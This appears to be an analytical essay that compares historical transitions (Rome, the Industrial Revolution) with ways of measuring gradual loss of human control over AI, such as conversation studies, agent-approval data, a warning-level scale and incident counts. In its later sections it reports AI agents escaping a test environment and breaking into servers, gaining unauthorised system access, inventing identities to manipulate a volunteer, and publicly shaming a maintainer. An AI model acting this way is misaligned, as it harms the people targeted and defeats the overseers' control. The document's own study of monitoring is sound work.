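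Flower lists three dates usually given for the end of the Roman Republic. In 49 BC Julius Caesar led his army into Italy and started a civil war. In 43 BC Mark Antony, Lepidus and Octavian, the future Augustus, took emergency powers. In 27 BC Octavian received the name Augustus and a command over the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* (1939) starts the story in 60 BC, when Pompey, Crassus and Caesar privately agreed to run Roman politics between them.

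Flower thinks a single 450-year republic is too long a period to be informative. She counts six republics, and in her account the traditional one, run by the leading families, ended in 88 BC, when the general Sulla marched a Roman army on Rome. Caesar overthrew a newer system that Sulla had imposed after winning a civil war. The proposed dates therefore span 61 years, even though most of those years fall within Cicero's lifetime, by far the best-documented part of the Republic.

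After 27 BC the Romans went on electing consuls, and the Senate went on meeting. Augustus left an account of his achievements to be published after his death, in which he wrote that in 28 and 27 BC he had transferred the state from his own power to the Senate and people. He claimed that from then on he had more influence than his colleagues in each office but no more official power. A gold coin from 28 BC bears a similar message, that he had restored the laws and rights of the Roman people.

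The claim was defensible in a narrow sense, since the Senate or the people had voted Augustus each of his powers and most had some precedent. But he commanded most of the legions, and from 23 BC he also held a tribune's powers, including the veto, without holding the office. Someone who tracked whether the people still voted for their officials would have seen no break until AD 14, when his successor Tiberius moved elections from the popular assemblies to the Senate. That was 40 years after the latest of the usual dates for the end of the Republic.

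Syme studied people rather than procedures, tracing the careers, marriages and alliances of the men who held office. He found that a faction loyal to Augustus, many of whose members came from Italian towns and from outside the old aristocracy, had replaced families destroyed by civil war and political murder. His approach resembles Moon and Boudreaux's advice to track who belongs to a decisive coalition as well as how it votes. An observer in 20 BC might have learned even more by asking when the Senate had last refused Augustus something important to him.

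Some Romans believed very early that their republic had ended. In 59 BC Cicero, a former consul, wrote to his friend Atticus that the republic had perished completely. Later that decade he wrote that the Romans had lost the republic long ago and kept only its name. Yet elections continued, and in 43 BC he led the Senate's resistance to Antony, which makes little sense unless he thought the republic could still be saved. Roman politicians also accused one another of wanting to be king so often that one more accusation carried little information. Even now it is hard to tell whether the letter of 59 BC was an early warning or a false alarm.

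Later writers divided along similar lines. Around AD 30 Velleius Paterculus, an officer who had served under Tiberius, wrote that Augustus had restored the old form of the republic. Cassius Dio, writing two centuries later, dated the monarchy to the settlement of 27 BC. According to Tacitus, few people objected when Augustus died in AD 14 because hardly anyone was left who had seen the republic. A Roman aged 60 that year had been born in 47 BC, during Caesar's civil war, and had no normal period to compare with the present. The bank that calibrated its test on two years of already declining figures also lacked a normal period for comparison.

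### The fall of the Western Roman Empire

In September 476 Odoacer, a barbarian officer in the Roman army in Italy, deposed the emperor Romulus Augustulus. No emperor replaced him in Italy, and textbooks date the fall of the Western Empire to that year. In 1973 the historian Arnaldo Momigliano described it as a fall without noise, because writers of the time barely mentioned it. Lea Niccolai, in *Why Did Rome Fall?*, suggests that anyone in Constantinople, the eastern capital, who had announced the end of the Roman Empire would have been ridiculed.

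Brian Croke (1983) argues in *A.D. 476* that the West was silent because nobody could tell whether the vacancy would last. The western throne had stood empty five times in the previous 21 years, once for almost seventeen months. An observer who waited until the new gap was longer than any of these would have raised the alarm in February 478. That date assumes the gap began in 476, but the eastern court still recognized Julius Nepos, whom Romulus's father had driven out in 475, as the legal emperor, and Odoacer minted coins in his name. Counting from Nepos's death in 480 moves the alarm to late 481.

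Everyday government in Italy also changed little. The Senate continued to meet, and Croke argues that it gained influence under Odoacer and Theoderic, the Gothic king who replaced him in 493. The eastern emperor still claimed authority over Italy, and in 536 an eastern army took Rome and put it back under an emperor. It is therefore doubtful that 476 was a point of no return, or even the end of the western empire.

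Croke traces the importance of 476 to the East. The earliest surviving work to state plainly that the Western Empire ended with Romulus is a chronicle that Marcellinus Comes, a Latin-speaking official in Constantinople, wrote around 518. Eustathius of Epiphaneia may have made the same point up to fifteen years earlier, but his history is lost and we know of it through a later writer. The observers who recognized 476 as an ending therefore did so about 27 to 42 years later, from a thousand miles away.

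In 1967 Marinus Wes developed another theory, that Marcellinus had copied the idea from a lost history by Symmachus, a senator in Rome who mourned the empire. Croke shows that the evidence for this is weak. Marcellinus listed the eastern consul first, and he treated western emperors as junior partners if the eastern court had recognised them and as usurpers if it had not. He called the fallen state the "Hesperian" empire, a phrase that was normal in Greek but rare in Latin prose. A senator in Rome would also have had more reason to date the empire's fall to 480, when the last emperor the Senate acknowledged died.

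Eastern chroniclers offered other dates too, and Marcellinus himself gave two.

| Year | Event | Who treated it as the end |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | The emperor Valentinian III kills his leading general, Aetius | Marcellinus |
| 465 | The emperor Severus dies, leaving the general Ricimer in charge | Theophanes, in the ninth century |
| 476 | Odoacer deposes Romulus | Marcellinus and probably Eustathius |
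| 480 | Nepos dies | The date Croke would expect from a Roman senator |

The choice of 454 is the most interesting for detecting a loss of control, because it depends on whether the West could still defend itself rather than on who was emperor. Marcellinus thought that nobody there could hold back the barbarians after Aetius's death. But he wrote this more than sixty years later, when he already knew that nobody had held them back.

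Politics also affected the choice of date. Niklas Fröhlich (2025), in *The Historiographical Crisis of the Fifth Century*, points out that Cassiodorus, an official under the Goths, likewise stopped numbering the emperors in the 450s. The vacancy in the eastern version gave Constantinople a reason to take Italy back, whereas Cassiodorus's version implied that the Goths had filled a throne that the East had no claim to.

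The date 476 then passed from Marcellinus and his eastern sources to the historian Jordanes, and through medieval chroniclers to Renaissance scholars and eighteenth-century German university historians. Croke remarks that established dates shape courses and anniversaries whether or not they are accurate. In 1976, scholars held conferences for the 1,500th anniversary.

### Records that failed along with the state

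Missing records partly explain the silence about 476. The Romans named each year after its two consuls, and the government sent the names to the provinces, probably with short official notices of victories, deaths and new emperors. People across the West used this information to keep chronicles, which flourished between about 430 and 460. Fröhlich shows that nearly all of these chronicles then stopped, and that writers did not return to the form until around 500.

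The breakdown is visible in the consular lists. After Valentinian III's murder in 455, the eastern and western courts often refused to recognise each other's consuls, and the names arrived late or not at all. One chronicler in Spain named a year after Ricimer "and whoever" the East had chosen. Another list, probably from North Africa, pairs two consuls who never held office together. The nineteenth-century editor Theodor Mommsen attributed this error to a false rumour. When Cassiodorus and others tried to fill in the missing decades, almost all of them had to rely on the same sparse notes.

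The gap in the records had much the same cause as the decline, so the gap was evidence of the decline, though analysts usually treat missing data as noise. A historian who looked only at the entries would find fewer disasters recorded in the 470s than in the 450s. The same could happen at a company that stopped logging overrides when it cut the staff who made them.

Some people in the West were alarmed long before 476. When the Goths sacked Rome in 410, St Jerome wrote from Bethlehem that "The City which had taken the whole world was itself taken" (quoted in Antigone's *When Did the Roman Empire Fall?*, 2024). But *East & West in the Fifth Century* describes an imperial recovery over the next decade that gave the Western Empire at least two more political generations. In 452 a chronicler in Gaul lamented that no province was free of barbarian settlers. Hydatius, a bishop in north-western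 Spain, ended his chronicle in 468 with a list of omens, and may have expected the world to end in 482.

Edward Watts (2011), in *John Rufus, Timothy Aelurus, and the Fall of the Western Roman Empire*, finds that in the East, too, opponents of the church council of Chalcedon were already talking about the end of the Roman Empire in the 470s. But they belonged to one side of a bitter religious dispute, and Watts thinks the vaguer remarks of other writers better represent what most people believed.

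### Collapse or transformation?

Historians also disagree about what ended. In the 1970s and 1980s, many came to see the fifth century as a transformation in which Roman landowners and barbarian newcomers reached an accommodation and much of Roman life continued under new kings. The survival of the Senate, the kings' use of Roman law and the strength of the Church all fit this view.

In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), a published conversation about their two books, Bryan Ward-Perkins and Peter Heather oppose the view that the Western Empire changed gradually rather than fell. Heather's book describes a violent military crisis in which the Huns drove other peoples into Roman territory, and the state, as it lost provinces, lost the taxes that paid for its army. The Vandals, for example, took some of the richest land in the West when they captured Carthage in 439. Ward-Perkins's book relies on archaeology.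 In the Roman period even fairly modest households had good pottery and tiled roofs. Afterwards such goods became rare across much of the West, and in Britain pottery-making fell below its level before the Roman conquest.

Ward-Perkins has the better evidence on living standards, and those who stress continuity have a good case on law and religion, so both can be right about the same century. The archaeology also gives different dates for different regions. The economy collapsed in Britain soon after 400, in the Aegean around 600, and in parts of the Middle East later still, so a trader in Antioch around 500 would have had good reason to think that little had collapsed.

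### The Industrial Revolution

Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures of the 1880s made the phrase "Industrial Revolution" common in English, dated its start to 1760. In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to between 1783 and 1802. Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of national output that showed growth speeding up sharply after 1780, which seemed to support Rostow. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised those growth estimates downwards. The table compares Deane and Cole's growth rates with Crafts's, in per cent a year.

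| Period | Output, Deane and Cole | Output, Crafts | Output per head, Deane and Cole | Output per head, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1780–1801 | 2.06 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| 1801–1831 | 3.06 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 0.52 |

One cause of the revision was that earlier estimates had given cotton too much weight too soon. Cotton grew very fast, but it made up less than 3% of industrial output in 1770. If cotton grows by 10% a year and all other industry by 1%, a weight of 3% for cotton gives an estimated growth rate of about 1.3% for industry as a whole, while a weight of 20% gives 2.8%.

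Lower estimates of growth after 1780 also imply that growth began earlier. Economists know nineteenth-century output fairly well and work backwards from it. On Deane and Cole's figures, output per head doubled between 1780 and 1831, while on Crafts's it rose by about a quarter. If both start from the same level in 1831, Crafts's figures imply that people in 1780 were about 60% richer than Deane and Cole's do, so some of the growth must have come before 1780.

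Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages obscured how much industry had changed. Change was fastest in a few regions, such as Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, and if a region producing a twentieth of the country's output doubles its production, national output rises by only 5%. Many of the new workers were women and children, whose work the records covered badly. New products and ways of organising work could also transform people's lives before they raised measured output much. Crafts and Harley replied the same year that growth had still been slow, but agreed that the economy's structure had changed a great deal. The two sides disagreed about some of the data, but mainly about whether a revolution has to show up in the growth rate.

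### Growth from 1600?

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put the onset much earlier. They estimate productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour, land and capital, in England from 1250. National output is hard to measure that far back, so they use real wages and population. With a fixed amount of land, more workers mean less output from each additional worker, and wages fall. In its simplest form, their model is

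w = φ + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of real wages, productivity and the number of workers, φ is a constant, and α measures how strongly a larger workforce pushes wages down. The Black Death killed so many people that the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s gives an estimate of α, which is 0.70.

In 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity must have been too. Afterwards both began to rise together. Even if wages stay the same while the population grows by 20%, productivity must have risen by about 14%. Bouscasse and colleagues find no growth in productivity before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

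Growth most likely began in 1600, but that date is far from certain. The simple model gives a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. The estimated size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the model. After 1810, productivity grows by 19% a decade in the simple model, compared with 5% in the full model, which allows for capital and for the declining importance of land as steam power spread.

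The estimates also changed between drafts, though the onset of growth stayed at 1600. In an early draft, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), growth was 4% a decade from 1600 and accelerated rapidly from 1810. In their March 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated growth of 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. In the version published in 2025, they lowered the estimate for the first phase to 2% and moved the acceleration back to 1810.

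Other researchers get very different results. Gregory Clark's series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Robert Allen estimates that farm productivity was 162% higher. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onwards, which would make even 1600 too late a starting date.

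### Did the classical economists notice?

Nobody living in 1650 could have detected growth of 2% a decade. It adds up to about 10% over fifty years, while a bad harvest could raise the price of bread by more than that in a few months.

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and in 1976 the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that Smith had not noticed the Industrial Revolution. Smith's example of the division of labour is a workshop that makes pins by hand, and he paid little attention to cotton or the new spinning machines. In Smith's defence, Richard Arkwright had opened his water-powered mill at Cromford only five years before the book came out, and James Watt's improved steam engine first went into commercial use the same year as the book. If output per head hardly grew between 1760 and 1780, as both sets of estimates indicate, there was also no acceleration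 in national income that Smith could have noticed.

E. A. Wrigley's deeper criticism was that the theory of Smith, Malthus and Ricardo gave them no reason to look to coal for an escape from the limits of land. All three expected growth to slow and eventually stop, because an economy that drew its food, fuel and raw materials from the land would run short of good land. That had been true of every economy they knew about, but coal was removing the limit as they wrote. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* in 1821, conceding that machines could harm workers, but he did not conclude that the old limits no longer applied.

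The indicators available to people at the time were also misleading. Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was growing, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to rapid population growth. People could not easily have worked that out then, because Britain held no census until 1801. In 1780 the writer Richard Price argued that England's population had been shrinking for decades, but it had grown by about 2 million since 1700.

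Less theoretical observers noticed the change sooner. In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, a magistrate who collected economic statistics, expressed astonishment at how fast manufacturing had progressed over the previous thirty years. He was writing about thirty years after the onset by Rostow's dates, or more than two hundred years after it if the onset was 1600.

### Why the dates differ

Better records would settle some of these disputes. A census in 1750 would have answered Price, and the chroniclers would not have depended on rumour if they had been reliably told the consuls' names. Continuous records of who makes which decisions would prevent similar ignorance about AI.

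Historians agree on what happened in 49 and 27 BC but disagree about which year the Roman Republic ended, because they define a republic differently. Someone who thinks a republic requires free competition for office will choose an earlier date than someone who thinks it requires only that the offices exist. More records would not settle this. Croke makes the same point about the beginning of Byzantine history, which scholars have dated from 330 to 717 depending on what they mean by "Byzantine". The current dispute over whether democracy has declined worldwide is also partly about definitions. Two observers of human control over AI could likewise disagree even with full access to an organisation's logs. They could at least state their definitions in advance, so that neither could pick one after seeing the figures to get the answer they preferred.

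Other disputes arise because the importance of an event depended on what happened later. Deposing an emperor was almost routine by 476, and that year's deposition came to mark the end of an empire only because nobody restored the western throne. England's growth after 1600 likewise became important because it continued. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, modest productivity growth can raise wages for centuries, but if it then stops, wages slowly sink back. Historians have found several such "golden ages" that did not lead to lasting growth. If English growth had faded in 1750, few people would now look for the origins of the modern economy in 1600.

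No monitor could have provided that knowledge at the time. An office that stops planning its own work in 2030 might start again in 2033, and an observer in 2031 cannot know whether it will. Trials in which staff work without the AI would show whether they can still plan their own work, but not whether they will go back to doing so. Disputes over onset also complicate the invented country's timetable, which assumed a known onset in January 2030. If historians cannot agree on the onset to within several decades, nobody can calculate the detection lag, even afterwards.

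### Are these unusual cases?

These three transitions may give too gloomy a picture, because historians argue about when a change began only if people didn't clearly recognise it at the time. A fair test would require studying a shift in power that people noticed quickly.

The Black Death caused a large shift in bargaining power in England, which landowners and the king recognised within about a year. The plague arrived in 1348 and made labour scarce, so workers could demand higher pay or leave for another employer. An ordinance of June 1349 tried to hold wages at their old level, and Parliament followed it with the Statute of Labourers in 1351.

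The landowners had three advantages over the Romans of the 470s. The change was sudden and far larger than normal variation, they remembered the wages they had paid before it, and they still made the laws even as they were losing power. But recognising the change early did not let them reverse it. Bouscasse and colleagues think the laws may have held wages down somewhat in the 1350s, but wages rose strongly in the 1360s.

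Societies can recognise a transfer of power quickly, as the objection says, but that is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which would be much slower. If AI replaced half of a country's workforce in two years, the Black Death would be the better comparison.

Another bias in the choice of cases makes the record look worse than it is. Historians seldom call a loss of power a transition if people noticed it early and reversed it. According to Roman tradition, in 451 BC the Romans suspended their normal offices and gave power to ten men to write down the laws. A second board of ten then refused to step down, and the Romans forced them out in 449 BC. Flower mentions the episode as an unrepublican interval within the Republic. Had the ten men kept power, historians might now date the end of the Republic to about 450 BC and debate whether anyone noticed at the time.

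## Records of how people use AI, and reports of incidents

AI companies automatically record what users ask for, what the AI does and often whether the user stops it. Researchers could use these records to study in detail how people use AI, but few outsiders can see them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that outside researchers can rely on analyses that AI companies publish, which often address the companies' own questions, or on public datasets, which may not show how most people use AI. Anthropic has tried letting three outside institutions run their own studies of its data. Most of the evidence so far, however, comes from Anthropic's own researchers or from users who post about AI misbehaviour online.

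### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of its four authors, also helped write the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position,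 and they might submit it because they are short of time.

Situational disempowerment does not require people to lose control, if control means an ability. The person who submitted the comment could still have written their own. Conversely, losing a skill does not count as situational disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The delivery company's managing director might not count as disempowered either, although nobody at the company could plan a route any more. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

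To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, a mild case might be Claude failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and a severe case might be Claude confirming a delusion about a government plot. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

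| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, as were about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

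These figures are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a mild conversation rated as moderate counts as a success by that measure. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes alone would produce a higher rate than the 1 in 1,300 it found. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the rates.

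The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, which may never turn into harm. Doctors have this potential too, because they control access to medicine and shape what patients believe about their health, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,100), they found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018% (about one in 5,600), users appeared to have done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and regretting it.

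The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who left a partner on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later would be counted only if they returned to the same conversation and told Claude. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs.

### Why the share of flagged conversations rose

Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if users have rated them with a thumbs up or thumbs down, so Sharma and colleagues used these to study the trend over time. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share rated as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose in the summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

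In the dispute over democratic decline, the experts who rate countries may have become stricter over the years. That could not have happened here, because the same models applied the same instructions to every month's conversations. But the conversations may have come from different people over time, or people's reasons for rating them may have changed.

Part of the rise may be a composition effect, because sensitive topics such as relationships made up a growing share of the sample. But the rate also rose within those topics, so this cannot explain all of it. Another composition effect could come from why people rate conversations. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month. They rate 4,000 of them because Claude failed at a simple task, and 300 of the other 6,000 have disempowerment potential, so the rate is 3%. If a better model halves the number of simple failures, the same 300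 conversations are now among 8,000, and the rate rises by a quarter, to 3.75%.

The rise also came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. If these models were the only cause, the rate should have jumped on release, but it climbed over several months. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has declined with each generation of models. The new models could still have had an indirect effect by attracting different users.

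| Possible cause of the rise | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More conversations about sensitive topics | Rates for each topic, which also rose |
| A change in who rates conversations, or why | A random sample of all conversations every month |
| New users who differ from earlier ones | Rates for a fixed group who joined before the rise |
| Users who are more willing to disclose problems | Repeated interviews with the same people |
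| Models that validate or direct users more | Replies by old and new models to the same saved messages |
| Users who defer to AI more than they used to | The trend in a fixed group, on the same topics and with the same model |

The monthly random sample would help most. Anthropic could produce it within its limits on storage by rating conversations soon after they take place and keeping only the scores. The sample from December 2025 could be the baseline, although it would come after any decline that began in June.

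So far, there is good evidence that the rate rose among rated conversations, but only weak evidence that it rose among Claude's users in general. Even this evidence became public only in January 2026, about seven months after the sharpest rise.

### Why satisfaction is a poor alarm

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to other conversations. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. In the study's examples, people had usually asked for what Claude gave them, such as confirmation of a suspicion, a judgement of a partner or a draft of a difficult message.

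Users' approval fell below average once they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own, but it stayed above average where they had adopted a distorted belief. A company that used satisfaction to monitor disempowerment would therefore see an improvement at first. It would see a decline only after people had acted and regretted it, and might never see one for false beliefs.

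This also matters for training, because companies use people's preferences to teach models how to respond. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness during training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring response barely changed how often answers were disempowering, so the scoring neither pushed Claude towards such answers nor corrected them.

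### Approvals and interruptions

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how closely people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes software. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as changing a file, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

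The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. The length of these longest turns fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so someone tracking only the median would have missed the change.

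Users may manually approve fewer of an agent's actions because they have good reason to trust it. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people lose little by intervening less often.

People who switch to automatic approval may already have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to click "approve" repeatedly no longer look closely at what they are approving. Someone in that state gives up little by switching to automatic approval, and the switch would come after the loss of oversight.

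In its February study, Anthropic favours a third explanation, that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. As evidence, it reports that users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because turns vary in how many actions they contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions, and each prompt from an expert about 12. If new users are like the novices and experienced users like the experts, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, only once per 133. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 17% of cases Claude was slow,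 stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

The difference between new and experienced users may also partly reflect which people become experienced users. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning.

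Data from outside Anthropic are broadly similar. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and corrected it even more often after it had finished. One turn in a thousand lasted at least 55 minutes. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than half of Anthropic's figure, which shows how much these measures depend on whose sessions researchers collect.

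By August 2026 Anthropic was putting more weight on inattention. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action and argues that many were clicking by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. An approval rate of 97% could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Telling these explanations apart requires putting known errors into the requests and checking whether users catch them. When Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, most missed the errors.

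Without such a test, companies could still record more than the approval rate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If a command takes ten seconds to read and users approve it in two, they are not reading it. Users who reject risky commands much more often than safe ones are probably reading them.

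On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. An analyst tracking manual approvals would see a large break in the series that month, caused by a change in settings. People can still switch back to manual approval, but the analyst could not tell from the logs whether, after a year of not reviewing individual actions, they could judge them well.

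Approval data could give Anthropic an early warning, but outsiders see the data only when the company publishes a study, and the studies leave out some of the most important sessions. The report on expertise found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. It covers only interactive sessions. The use it excludes is a substantial share of the total, and people are presumably less involved in it. If work moves from interactive to unattended sessions, the reported figures could stay at 70% and 20% while the human share of decisions falls across all use of the agent.

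### A scale of warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which draw up lists of signs that an attack is coming and then watch for them. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they distinguish an indicator, meaning a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, from an indication, which is documented evidence that it has occurred. They list seven indicators:

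- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the system's operators did not intend
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access to systems that are off limits
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual weakening of safe behaviour after release

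The evidence then determines a warning level from 1 to 5, above a baseline of 0.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different real uses, or two or more indicators together |
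| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work and harm is large |

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. That August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigned Level 2 after three sets of incidents. Agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent had invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

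The choice of Level 2 is debatable. The think tank identified three indicators in the British case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), but its own scale places two or more indicators in the same system under Level 3, and lists three or more in one case under Level 4. One could defend Level 2 on the grounds that these were tests, even if they reached real systems, and that the higher levels also describe wider patterns. But the scale doesn't quantify "isolated" or "widespread", so two careful analysts could apply the published definitions and still assign different levels to the same events.

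The bigger limitation for detecting gradual disempowerment is that all seven indicators describe misbehaviour by an AI system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions, but none of the indicators measures that influence. For ten years, the software at the delivery company did what its customer asked, so the company could have stayed at Level 0 throughout.

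### Counting incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried to count misbehaviour by AI systems in ordinary use. They collected 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI alongside signs of a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a conversation. One AI model discarded about 95% of the posts, and a second scored the rest for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

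Nearly three-quarters of these had the minimum score of 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer who maintains a popular software library after he rejected its code.

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply talking about the subject more. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3 times. The increase in incidents is also far too large to be chance. But statistical significance cannot show why the count rose, because

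recorded incidents = AI sessions × incidents per session × share that somebody notices and posts.

If the number of sessions doubles and the share of incidents that people post rises from 2% to 5%, the count rises fivefold even if the AI behaves as before. Use of agents was growing quickly, and the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The evidence in people's posts may also have improved as they moved from chatbots to agents. An agent's log records which files it deleted, so a larger share of complaints could have passed the scoring. The comparison with other posts would not remove that effect.

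Later figures do not follow the trend consistently. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the figure for June. July's total is about the same as the total for the month to 12 March, so the monthly figure must have fallen sharply between March and June. Either incidents became less common in the spring, or the centre's monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, now counts them differently. According to the newspaper Eastern Eye, the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers' posts about their work, and the observatory expects the true number to be higher.

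A fixed amount of checking would give a more reliable trend than counting reported incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems without permission, or about one in 23,500. If it reviewed a similar set of runs every quarter, publicity could not raise the rate, although harder tests could. Incidents can also go unnoticed for months, since the earliest of the six dated from April and Anthropic did not find it until late July.

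Legal deadlines shorten only part of this delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours from January 2027. A developer cannot report an incident it has not discovered, so neither deadline would have revealed an April break-in before July. New York's law will also produce reports where there were none before, and the first year's figures will reflect companies' compliance as much as AI behavior. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes, which posts on X can sometimes provide.

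Gradual disempowerment can happen without any incidents. When a bank adds a fifth AI to its credit committee, or a shortlist leaves out the option everyone would have preferred, nothing malfunctions, so there is no obvious failure to report. Incident counts can even fall as oversight gets worse. Suppose agents do something their users did not want 1,000 times a month, and users notice and report 30% of cases, or 300. If users then watch less closely and report only 10%, the count falls by two-thirds to 100, even though the agents behave no better.

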